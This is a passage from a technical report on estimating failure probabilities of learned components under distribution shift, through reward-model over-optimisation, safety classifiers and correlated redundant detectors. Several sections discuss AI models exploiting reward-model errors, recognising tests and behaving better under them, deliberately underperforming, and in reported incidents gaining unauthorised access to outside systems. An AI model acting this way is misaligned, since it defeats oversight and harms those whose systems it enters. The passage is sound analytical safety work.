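The method can also reach its average by producing sets that contain every label. Suppose α is 1%, γ is 0.05 and the setting starts at α. One miss lowers the setting from 0.01 to −0.0395, and each success raises it by 0.0005. While the setting is negative, every set contains all labels, so the next 79 sets cannot miss. They bring the average down to one miss in 80, or 1.25%, but give a planner no information. The misses may also cluster at the start of every snowfall, which a long-run average does not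 show. And when a car overlooks a pedestrian, the error is seldom detected, so an obstacle detector lacks the feedback that the method needs.

Engineers can instead collect a labelled sample after the conditions have changed. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses half of such a sample to train an audit model, which predicts whether the old network's answer is right. The method then combines the two models' outputs and calibrates the result on the other half. This guarantees average coverage under the new conditions, whatever the shift was, as long as later inputs are exchangeable with the fresh sample. The conditions must therefore stop changing long enough for someone to label the data.

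A small audit can detect a large increase in the miss rate. If the sign detector's miss rate has risen to 1%, an audit of 300 approaches has a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. But it again takes 15,000 approaches to confirm that the rate is still below 2 in 10,000.

Recalibrating with fresh labels also doesn't improve the network itself. Siahkali and colleagues trained classifiers on clean images, calibrated them for 80% coverage, and then changed the images' appearance and added noise. For handwritten digits, coverage fell to 72%, 37% and 24% at three increasing noise levels. Recalibrating on labelled noisy images restored 80% coverage at the highest noise level, but the average prediction set then contained 5.5 of the ten digits.

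### Shift detection in the COVID-19 pandemic

If labels are scarce, engineers might check first whether the inputs have changed. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested how much such a check reveals, using supply-chain records from the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained classifiers for eight tasks on records from before February 2020. These classifiers were collections of decision trees, not neural networks. Lee calibrated them for 90% coverage on half of the records from February to July 2020, measured coverage on the other half and again on later records, and repeated this with 50 random seeds. The results included:

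| What the classifier predicted | Possible labels | Coverage, February to July 2020 | Coverage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Three standard shift detectors raised an alarm for all eight tasks, including the sales office, where nothing went wrong. The strength of their signals correlated only weakly with the loss of coverage (at most 0.19). A correlation across eight tasks is imprecise, but whatever its true value, an engineer could not tell from the alarms alone which three classifiers had become nearly useless.

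The detectors respond to any difference in the inputs, but coverage depends on the inputs the classifier relies on. For shipping condition and sales group, the most important input was a document number, and only about 2% of the numbers appeared in both periods. Later records always bring new document numbers, so some of the loss may come from a poor choice of input. The pandemic probably mattered too, since the losses were 6 to 143 times smaller when Lee repeated the exercise on records from 2018 and 2019.

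Lee proposes measuring how much a classifier depends on its most important input. This dependence had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage in the eight tasks, but only 0.43 when Lee used neural networks, so developers of perception networks can't rely on this measure. Adaptive conformal inference raised coverage by 48 to 72 points in the three worst tasks, but for the sales group the prediction sets grew to include 74% to 89% of the 459 labels.

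### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

Unlike Lee's detectors, which compared whole data sets, a runtime monitor checks each input or run while the system is working. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for robots controlled by a single large network that receives camera images and a written instruction. The monitor is a small network that takes the large network's internal activity as input and raises an alarm when a failure seems likely.

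They calibrated the alarm threshold to meet two targets at once: a limit on false alarms in successful episodes and a minimum share of failures detected before they happened. Each of the 14 runs on simulated tasks withheld some tasks from training and calibration, and eight withheld a whole skill, such as pushing a button. For most choices of targets, the method set no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs because the data did not support one. In the remaining runs, both targets were met on new episodes of familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target was met in 40% to 86% of these runs and the detection target in 57% to 90%, depending on the targets chosen.

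An alarm that sets no threshold when it can't guarantee its false-alarm target is an improvement over an earlier calibration method, which always set a threshold and met its target on unseen tasks in at most 21% of runs. But an analyst can't use the alarm's 90% confidence level as evidence in a fault tree, because it holds in as few as 40% of runs.

Podolinsky and colleagues also scored several monitors by the share of failures detected in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Alarms at random would score at most about 20. In the runs with a withheld skill, the scores were:

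| Monitor | Familiar skills | Withheld skill |
|---|---|---|
| The new monitor | 67.8 | 39.0 |
| An earlier learned monitor | 62.5 | 30.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 71.2 | 15.9 |
| Euclidean distance | 68.5 | 19.0 |

The two distance monitors check whether the network's internal activity is closer to that of past failures or past successes. They performed best of the four monitors on familiar skills but no better than chance on a new one, so a monitor's performance on familiar inputs does not reliably predict how well it will work on unfamiliar ones.

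Developers can widen the range of inputs used to train and calibrate a monitor. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this by adding runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions. On a physical robot, the added runs raised the monitor's F1 score, which balances missed failures against false alarms, from 0.41 to 0.54 for one control network and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another. For the first network, an alarm that always sounded would have scored 0.73. F1 favours such an alarm when most runs fail, but the comparison still shows that the monitor was far from dependable.

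A fault tree can treat such a monitor like the check for leaving the ODD, with a branch for the failures it misses. If 1 demand in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the network fails on half of those, as in the ODD example, a monitor that misses 60% of these failures lets through 3 failures per 10,000 demands, which already exceeds Pai's target.

The share that the monitor misses is the hardest of these figures to estimate, because there is no sample of unanticipated inputs. Withheld skills are a reasonable substitute, but each skill counts as only one observation, however many episodes it contains. If a ninth skill is exchangeable with the eight that Podolinsky and colleagues withheld, the chance that the monitor does worse on it than on any of the eight can be as high as 1 in 9, and testing more episodes of the same eight skills would not reduce that chance.

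False alarms cause a separate problem when failures are rare. If the failure probability is 2 in 10,000, and a monitor detects 90% of failures but also raises an alarm in 10% of successful runs, only about one alarm in 560 signals a real failure. People who have to respond to every alarm will soon stop taking them seriously.

### Shift that the system causes

A controller can change the inputs it later receives, as the TaxiNet example showed. It can also change how people behave. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) describes a car that keeps a safety margin around a pedestrian's predicted path. Engineers calibrate the margin on recorded paths, then adjust the car's driving to suit it. If the car accelerates harder as a result, pedestrians cross differently, and the recorded paths no longer represent their behavior.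 New recordings would lead to a new margin, which would change the driving again.

Their solution is to change the driving in steps. The car starts with a margin wide enough to be safe, such as 2 metres. After each batch of drives, the engineers recalibrate the margin and add an allowance for the effect of the next change. Suppose recalibrating on the recorded paths gives a margin of 1.2 metres, and each change of 1 metre per second squared in the car's acceleration can shift the pedestrian's path by at most 1.5 metres. A new driving policy that changes the acceleration by at most 0.4 metres per second squared then needs another 0.6 metres, for a total of 1.8 metres.

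The guarantee depends on that figure of 1.5 metres, and no such figure may exist for pedestrians. Someone deciding whether to cross either steps out or waits, and a slightly faster car can change that decision. The method suits machines better because engineers can often calculate how strongly a machine responds.

Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated six drones carrying a load together, with a margin for errors in the force each drone applied. They recalibrated the margin over five rounds of 500 missions, separately for the three light and three heavy drones, aiming for 90% coverage with 95% confidence. The final margins covered 99.9% of missions for the light drones and 96.1% for the heavy ones. They counted each mission as one data point because drones in the same mission affect each other. With 500 missions per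 round, even a perfect record could not support a claim, at 95% confidence, that errors exceed the margin in less than about 0.6% of missions.

### Evidence after retraining

Developers often respond to a shift by retraining the network, but this doesn't always work. In a trial with a single random seed, Lee retrained the classifiers every quarter, and coverage rose by 19 points for the shipping condition but only from 0% to 2.2% for the sales group. Like a corrected program, a retrained network also needs new tests, because the old evidence may no longer apply. A conformal threshold calculated from the old network's scores no longer guarantees coverage.

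The old evidence still sets a limit if engineers know how often the two networks disagree:

P(new network fails) ≤ P(old network fails) + P(outputs differ)

The new network can fail where the old one succeeded only if their outputs differ, so its failure rate is at most the old network's failure rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. Engineers can measure the disagreement rate without labels. But if the old sign detector fails on 0.02% of approaches and the new one disagrees with it on 1%, the limit is 1.02%, which is as unhelpful as the total variation bound.

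Labelling the cases where the old and new detectors disagree gives a much better comparison, because only those cases make their failure probabilities differ. If the detectors disagree on 1% of 100,000 recorded approaches, engineers need to label 1,000. If only the new detector is wrong in 3 of these and only the old one in 15, the estimated miss rate has fallen by 12 in 100,000.

Engineers need the old detector's miss rate under present conditions to turn this difference into a failure probability. If they retrained the detector because conditions had changed, they no longer trust their figure for that rate. A network that helps to steer is also harder to test, because the recordings show what the camera saw while the old network was in control. The new network may take the vehicle to positions that appear in none of the recordings, so engineers have to run part of the new test with the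 new network driving.

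## Reward models, safety classifiers and agents that react to tests

A search process can make errors that were rare in a test sample common in use, because it picks out the inputs that a component gets wrong. Weather, wear and new kinds of road user also change a component's inputs, but they don't select for its errors.

### Choosing the best of n answers

In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates n answers to a prompt, and the program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. A larger n raises the chance of finding a strong answer. It can also make it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

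Suppose a reward model grossly overrates one answer in 1,000 and scores all others correctly. An overrated answer always beats the others, so the program returns one whenever the n answers include at least one:

P(overrated answer chosen) = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

This is 0.1% for n = 1, 9.5% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent and that every prompt has the same share of overrated answers. For a given average share, this even spread is the worst case. If overrated answers occurred on only 1% of prompts and made up a tenth of the answers there, the overall share would still be 1 in 1,000, but the program would choose an overrated answer at most 1% of the time. The calculation is also pessimistic in assuming that overrated answers always win.

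Best-of-n sampling causes a bounded distribution shift, since no answer can be more than n times as common among the chosen answers as among random ones. At n = 100, the ratio bound used earlier for covariate shift therefore limits overrated answers to at most 10% of those chosen. The actual share, 9.5%, is close to this limit because choosing the highest-scoring answer favours answers that the reward model overrates.

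To keep the probability below 1% at n = 1,000, the reward model can overrate at most about 1 answer in 100,000. To show this by random sampling, people would have to label about 300,000 answers and find no gross errors. Developers can avoid most of this labeling if they treat each selection as one demand, run the whole procedure on 300 prompts and have people check only the 300 chosen answers. The language model still has to generate 300,000 answers, and the result holds only for that model and for n up to 1,000.

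### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Developers often judge a reward model by the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. This measure can be very misleading, as two invented reward models show. In both examples, true answer quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Model A is the model described above, and the answers it overrates are of average quality. It ranks 99.9% of random pairs correctly. Model B adds an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1 to every score and ranks only 75% of pairs correctly.

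| n | Model A chooses an overrated answer | Average quality with A | Average quality with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.52 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 0.00 | 2.72 |

At n = 1,000, Model B gives much better answers than Model A, even though it makes 250 times as many ranking mistakes on random pairs, because its errors are never large enough to outweigh true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that with independent normal errors, a higher score always means higher true quality on average, though not as high as the score suggests. True quality can fall as the score rises only if the errors are of another kind, such as Model A's rare but very large ones.

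Average quality also differs from a failure probability. Between n = 10 and n = 100, the average quality of the answers A chooses rises by half, while the chance that it chooses an overrated one rises almost tenfold. A developer who picked the n with the highest average quality would accept an overrated answer about one time in eight.

Real reward models can show the same reversal. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that on validation tasks, reward models that reason before scoring consistently beat those that score directly, but that this advantage shrinks, and often reverses, once developers train a language model against them. Gao and colleagues had earlier found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, but they compared models from a single family.

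### Measured curves of over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first careful measurements of this effect. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised answers against the smaller models, and recorded the large model's score for those answers as the "true" reward R.

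They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the results fitted two formulas:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β the loss that eventually overtakes it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then successfully used it to predict results up to n = 60,000. This extrapolation is smaller than the values of n suggest, because d only rises from 2.4 to 3.2.

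Developers can thus state average reward as a function of optimisation pressure within one set-up. Choosing a safe n from the curve is harder, because the best n is sensitive to β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, or an n of about 1,400. If β is 0.25 instead, the best n is about 150. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, but less cleanly with the amount of training data. Gao and colleagues also found no satisfactory formula for the smaller model's own score, which is the only one a developer can see without collecting new judgements.

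KL divergence also does not measure optimization pressure consistently across methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same gain. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates the problem with an exact calculation for a toy model with five possible outputs. The average true reward starts at about 0.31. Under one faulty reward model, best-of-n sampling raises it to 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10, while a more restricted search ends at 0.60. Under another reward model, whose largest error falls on an output that was already common, the restricted search can end at only 0.04. The damage depends on the search method and on which outputs the reward model gets wrong, as well as on the KL budget.

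Later studies support the general shape of the curves more than any particular formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 as the judge, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of training data can support. They proved, for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that

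average gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons in the training data, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit, and only more data can. More data helps slowly, since a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √ln M by just 40%.

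Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. For the smallest reward model, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, and ln M explained 99.0%. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. For the larger reward models, the advantage of √ln M was clearer when the training labels contained no noise.

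This is good evidence about the benefit of optimisation, but a fault tree requires a limit on the harm. The theorem limits the average gain, but it does not limit how far reward can fall after the peak or how often a disastrous answer is chosen. Aouad and colleagues also located each peak using the judge's scores, which a developer would have to replace with human labels. They left tests with human preferences and with policy training for future work.

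The old curve is at best a starting point for a new language model. Gao and colleagues found that language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence, which suggests some transfer between model sizes. But the researchers warned that their formulas may break down once models are capable enough to actively manipulate the reward model. Models have become much more capable since 2022, so developers should measure each new combination of language model and reward model at the optimization pressure they intend to use.

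Repairs can move the peak without removing the dependence on n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes pessimism, which generally means marking down answers whose scores are doubtful. If such a repair removed nine in ten of the overrated answers in the example, the probability of choosing one would fall from 63% to 9.5% at n = 1,000, but it would be 63% again at n = 10,000.

### Safety classifiers and persistent users

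A safety classifier checks the requests to an AI model, or the model's answers, and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Suppose it misses 1% of the harmful requests in a sample of ordinary traffic. Many of the people who sent them may have given up after one refusal. A determined user changes the request and tries again, so their chance of eventually getting a harmful request through may be higher than 1%.

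If each attempt to bypass a safeguard had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%. Independence is doubtful, however, because a deterministic classifier gives the same result each time it receives the same request, and a user who learns from refusals may do better with each attempt. A per-attempt success rate therefore means little without information about who is trying and how much they have already learned.

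A per-effort figure is more useful. It treats one person's whole effort as a single demand and gives the probability that someone with a stated level of skill, access and time gets a harmful request through. If 20 skilled testers work for 40 hours each and all fail, the upper limit on the success probability is 14% per tester at 95% confidence, regardless of how many requests they sent. The limit applies only to the version they tested and to people no more capable than the testers.

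The response to failed attempts changes the result as well. If s is the chance of success on each attempt and b the chance that a failed attempt leads to a permanent ban, then:

P(success before a ban) = s / (s + (1 − s)b)

If s is 1% and b is 10%, about 9% of persistent users succeed. Without bans, all of them eventually would. The formula assumes that s is constant and that banned users can't return under another name.

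An analyst also needs to know how many people will try. If 500 people each have an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is over 99%. If someone who succeeds shares the method, everyone else's chance rises at once, so even a correct per-effort figure may not last.

Published measurements rarely take this form. Rabanser and colleagues limit their agent reliability measures to natural variation and incidental faults, and exclude adversarial attacks. They also keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide an agent that acts safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Anthropic came closer to measuring effort in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the model's tests. The card reports a one-week live bug bounty for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material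 a model reads in order to redirect the model.

Statistical guarantees have the same limitation. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, notes that they bound only the rate of violations over a distribution of requests. A user who chooses requests because they get through is not drawing from that distribution.

A classifier can also miss harmful requests because they never reach it. If 5% of harmful requests bypass the classifier and it misses 1% of the rest, the overall miss rate is about 6%. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed a classifier gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Testing the classifier's accuracy cannot detect such a gap, so the fault tree needs a separate branch for it.

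### Models that can recognise a test

The AI model under test may itself respond to the difference between a test and real use. Suppose it takes a harmful action on 1% of the demands it believes are real and on 0.01% of those it believes are tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, the developer measures:

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011

If the model recognises all real demands as real, its failure probability in use is 1%, nine times the measured figure. If it also recognised every test, developers would measure 0.01%, and running more tests would narrow the confidence interval around that figure without bringing the estimate closer to 1%.

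Making the tests look realistic to people does not solve this, because a difference too small for a person to notice, such as an unusually tidy file name, could change the model's whole behaviour. Test demands are then not exchangeable with demands in use, since they differ in something that affects how the model behaves.

The total variation bound shows that failure probabilities in tests and in real demands can differ substantially even when the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose tests and real demands are equally common, and the best possible use of the available cues distinguishes them with 55% accuracy. The failure probabilities could then differ by as much as 10 percentage points. To keep the possible difference to no more than 1 in 10,000, that accuracy would have to be at most 50.005%. The actual difference may be smaller, because a model need not use every available cue. But developers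 can't directly measure such a small advantage over chance, especially if the model's outputs don't show what it has recognised.

Current evidence shows that models sometimes recognise tests, but not how much this distorts failure rates. The system card for Opus 4.8 mentions "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness", although it reports better behaviour than Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes signs of awareness in some simulated deployments. The researchers mainly chose case studies in which the model did not say it was in a test, but they accept that this falls far short of ruling out subtler awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

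Training can make the problem worse. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that it is hard to tell whether developers have taught their models to game alignment benchmarks. A benchmark that influences training becomes an optimisation target, like a reward model's score, and loses some of its value as a measurement.

A model can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

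These incidents are difficult to turn into a rate. Anthropic found three in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth among transcripts that the scan had missed, and then searched about 481 million transcripts. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, mainly because the larger search included many activities with little opportunity for such an incident. A meaningful rate would count only the runs in which a model believed it was offline but could reach the internet.

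The larger search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring but weak evidence that the search is accurate. Even if it had only a 50% chance of finding each incident, independently of the others, it would find all four about 6% of the time.

### A risk judgement based on limited capabilities

When safeguards have no reliable failure probability, developers can argue instead that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's risk report uses arguments about both safeguards and capability. It covers an internal model and Mythos 5, then among the company's most capable models, and considers whether they might, for example, sabotage safety research or escape human control. The report breaks the risk down much as a fault tree does, but its estimates are mostly verbal. For instance, it rates severe, unnoticed misalignment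 that widely affects a model's behaviour as "very unlikely", and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought it most likely that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version suggested to them that monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

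The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. Their criticism of the evidence is therefore more informative than their agreement about the level of risk, which they could not check against independent measurements.

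A simple product shows what it means to rely on capability:

P(catastrophe) = P(model attempts it) × P(model is able) × P(safeguards fail)

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. Suppose, for illustration, that the factors are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.5, so their product is 5 in 100,000. If a later model is certainly able, one factor of 0.01 becomes 1 and the product rises a hundredfold to 5 in 1,000, even though the safeguards have not changed. An argument from limited capability can be sound for today's model, but it doesn't help estimate how likely the safeguards are to fail, and that estimate may be needed for the next model.

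Evidence for the capability factor is also becoming harder to obtain. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on trends and on information from Anthropic. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much wider access to internal data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

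A model that recognises a capability test might deliberately perform below its ability, which would undermine this evidence too. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on its claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight. Anthropic acknowledges in the risk report that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

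## Combining components whose failures are correlated

Engineers often give two or more components the same job so that one can catch what another misses. The fault tree then joins their failures with an AND gate, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Two detectors that each miss 1 obstacle in 100 miss only 1 in 10,000 together if their misses are independent. If they always miss the same obstacles, together they still miss 1 in 100.

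### The joint failure probability

Suppose each of two components fails with probability p, and their failures have a correlation of r. A correlation of 0 means that they coincide only as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that they always coincide. Then:

P(both fail) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

This follows from the definition of correlation. Give each component a score of 1 when it fails and 0 when it doesn't. The covariance of the two scores is P(both fail) − p², the variance of each is p(1 − p), and r is the covariance divided by the variance. For p = 0.01, the formula gives:

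| Correlation | P(both fail) | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 11 times |
| 0.6 | 0.0060 | 60 times |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 times |

Dividing the formula by p gives the probability that one component fails when the other has failed, which is p + r(1 − p). When p is small, this is close to r. A correlation of 0.1 therefore means the second detector misses about one in ten of the obstacles the first one misses, no matter how rarely it misses obstacles overall.

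The same correlation increases the joint failure probability by a larger factor when the components are more reliable. Compared with independent failures, a correlation of 0.01 doubles the joint failure probability when each component fails with probability 0.01, and multiplies it by about 100 when each fails with probability 0.0001.

### Inputs that are hard for every component

Components can fail together even if their developers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee showed this in the 1980s for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) summarises their work and what followed from it.

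Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. Two teams that work separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the operational profile gives:

P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = p² + variance of θ(x)

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose each version fails with probability 0.001 on the 99% of inputs that are easy and with probability 0.5 on the 1% that are hard. Each version then fails on about 0.6% of inputs. Two versions both fail on 0.25% of inputs, which is 70 times the rate expected if their failures were independent and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41.

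Littlewood and Miller extended this model to teams that use different methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for the other. A covariance then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If each method in the example had its own 1% of hard inputs, with no overlap, versions built with the two methods would fail together on about 0.001% of inputs, less than a third of what independence predicts. Using different methods can therefore make joint failures rarer than independence predicts, but only if the methods tend to fail on different inputs.

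Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. They had 27 programmers at two universities write a program from the same specification, without contact with each other. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran them all on the same million random inputs. Versions failed on the same input far more often than independence predicts. A later analysis traced most of the coincident failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations.

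Neural networks can similarly have difficulty with the same inputs. Two networks from different companies may both have been trained on few pictures of fallen trees at dusk, and such a tree is equally hard to see in the images from both cameras.

### Six detectors on a freight train

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) gives a complete calculation for a learned component with redundancy. The system is for a freight train with no staff on board that travels at up to 120 kilometres per hour. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. The target is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3.

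Each module has two channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. The full system has three modules, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track. It therefore fails to brake for an obstacle only if all six channels miss it. This design also causes more false alarms, since a false report from any channel stops the train. If each channel independently reported a nonexistent obstacle on 1% of occasions, the train would brake needlessly on almost 6%.

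Gleirscher and colleagues propose testing each channel with a method based on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets someone has to buy to collect every card in a set. Here the cards are classes of images that the channel recognises as obstacles. Testers draw random obstacle images until they have seen every known class. They then suppose that the channel misses one further class, and calculate how many draws would very probably include it. If no new class turns up in that many draws, they conclude that the list is complete.

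Gleirscher and colleagues prefer this method to counting misses in a random sample because small failure probabilities require very large samples, but their method also needs very large samples. If the overlooked class makes up 1 in 10,000 obstacles, testers need about 30,000 images to have a 95% chance of seeing it. This is the same sample size, 3/p, as in any test without failures. The image collection also has to contain such obstacles.

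For the calculation itself, they assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. Published results suggested to them that neither kind of channel could yet get below 2%. They also assume two obstacles or episodes of degraded images a day. If all misses are independent:

one module: 2/24 × 0.04² ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

three modules: 2/24 × (0.04²)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for one module, less than half the correct figure. The error does not affect the final result, which is correct and almost 300 times below the target.

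### Whether different pixels show independent errors

The result depends on all six channels failing independently. Gleirscher and colleagues recognise fog, snow and sandstorms as common causes, and they expect at least one channel to detect that its images are unusable and stop the train. For other conditions, they propose a statistical test. For each image, an algorithm identifies the pixels that led each of two channels to its answer. A chi-squared test, a standard check for independence, then compares the two sets of pixels across many images. If the test finds no dependence, they conclude that the channels' misses are independent.

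Two channels can rely on different pixels and still miss the same obstacle, so a difference in pixels doesn't show that their failures are independent. One channel might look for the outline of a fallen branch and the other for the texture of its bark, and dusk can hide both. The pixels a channel relies on don't determine its answer, because the same pixels can support either answer. Comparing pixels can also lead an analyst to reject a good pair of channels, because two channels that correctly recognise a lorry on the track should both rely on the pixels that show it.

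Comparing the misses themselves is more direct, but it takes a lot of data. In a test with 10,000 obstacles, two independent channels that each miss 4% would miss about 16 of the same obstacles. If 1% of each channel's misses had a shared cause, that number would rise to about 20, a difference that chance alone can easily produce.

Testing all six channels together is much more informative. In a test of 10,000 obstacles, all six would miss the same obstacle about four times with the shared cause, but almost never if their misses were independent.

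### Adding a common cause

Engineers call the failure of several components for one shared reason a common-cause failure. Suppose that 1% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects all six, such as a grey tarpaulin lying on grey ballast. These shared misses occur on c = 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004 of demands. Let a be the probability that a channel misses an obstacle on the other demands, here about 0.0396. The probability that all m channels miss an obstacle is then:

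P(all m miss) = c + (1 − c) × aᵐ

| Channels | Hazards per hour if independent | Hazards per hour with 1% of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

With six channels, the shared cause raises the hazard rate to about 3 in 100,000 per hour, which is more than 300 times the target and almost 100,000 times the rate calculated by assuming independence. The shared cause makes little difference with two channels, so an engineer who tested a single module and found good agreement with the independent calculation could still be badly wrong about three modules. Going from four channels to six lowers the calculated rate by a factor of about 600 but hardly changes the real rate.

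The largest shared fraction s that the target allows follows from:

2/24 × 0.04 × s ≤ 10⁻⁷, so s ≤ 0.00003

The system meets its target only if all six channels miss the same obstacle at most about 1.2 times per million obstacles, or about 3 times per 100,000 misses by any one channel. To show this by testing, engineers need about 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss, which takes 30 million hours at two obstacles a day. Any system with the same target needs a failure-free test of that length. Redundancy therefore reduces testing only if engineers have another reason to believe that joint misses are this rare.

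Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that the European rail standard EN 50129 is an obstacle to using their result, because it accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. They therefore propose certification under ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which lets them include errors left over from training.

### Measured correlations between image networks

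Failures of real networks are much more correlated than these calculations allow. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of small networks on handwritten letters and on small colour photographs, varying the training data, the architecture and the method of setting the initial weights.

| | Handwritten letters | Colour photographs |
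|---|---|---|
| Same training data | 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Separate training data | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.65 to 0.66 |

Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. The networks were tiny and far less accurate than today's, so the exact values are mainly of historical interest. But the results show that two networks with different architectures, trained on different images, can still have an error correlation near 0.6.

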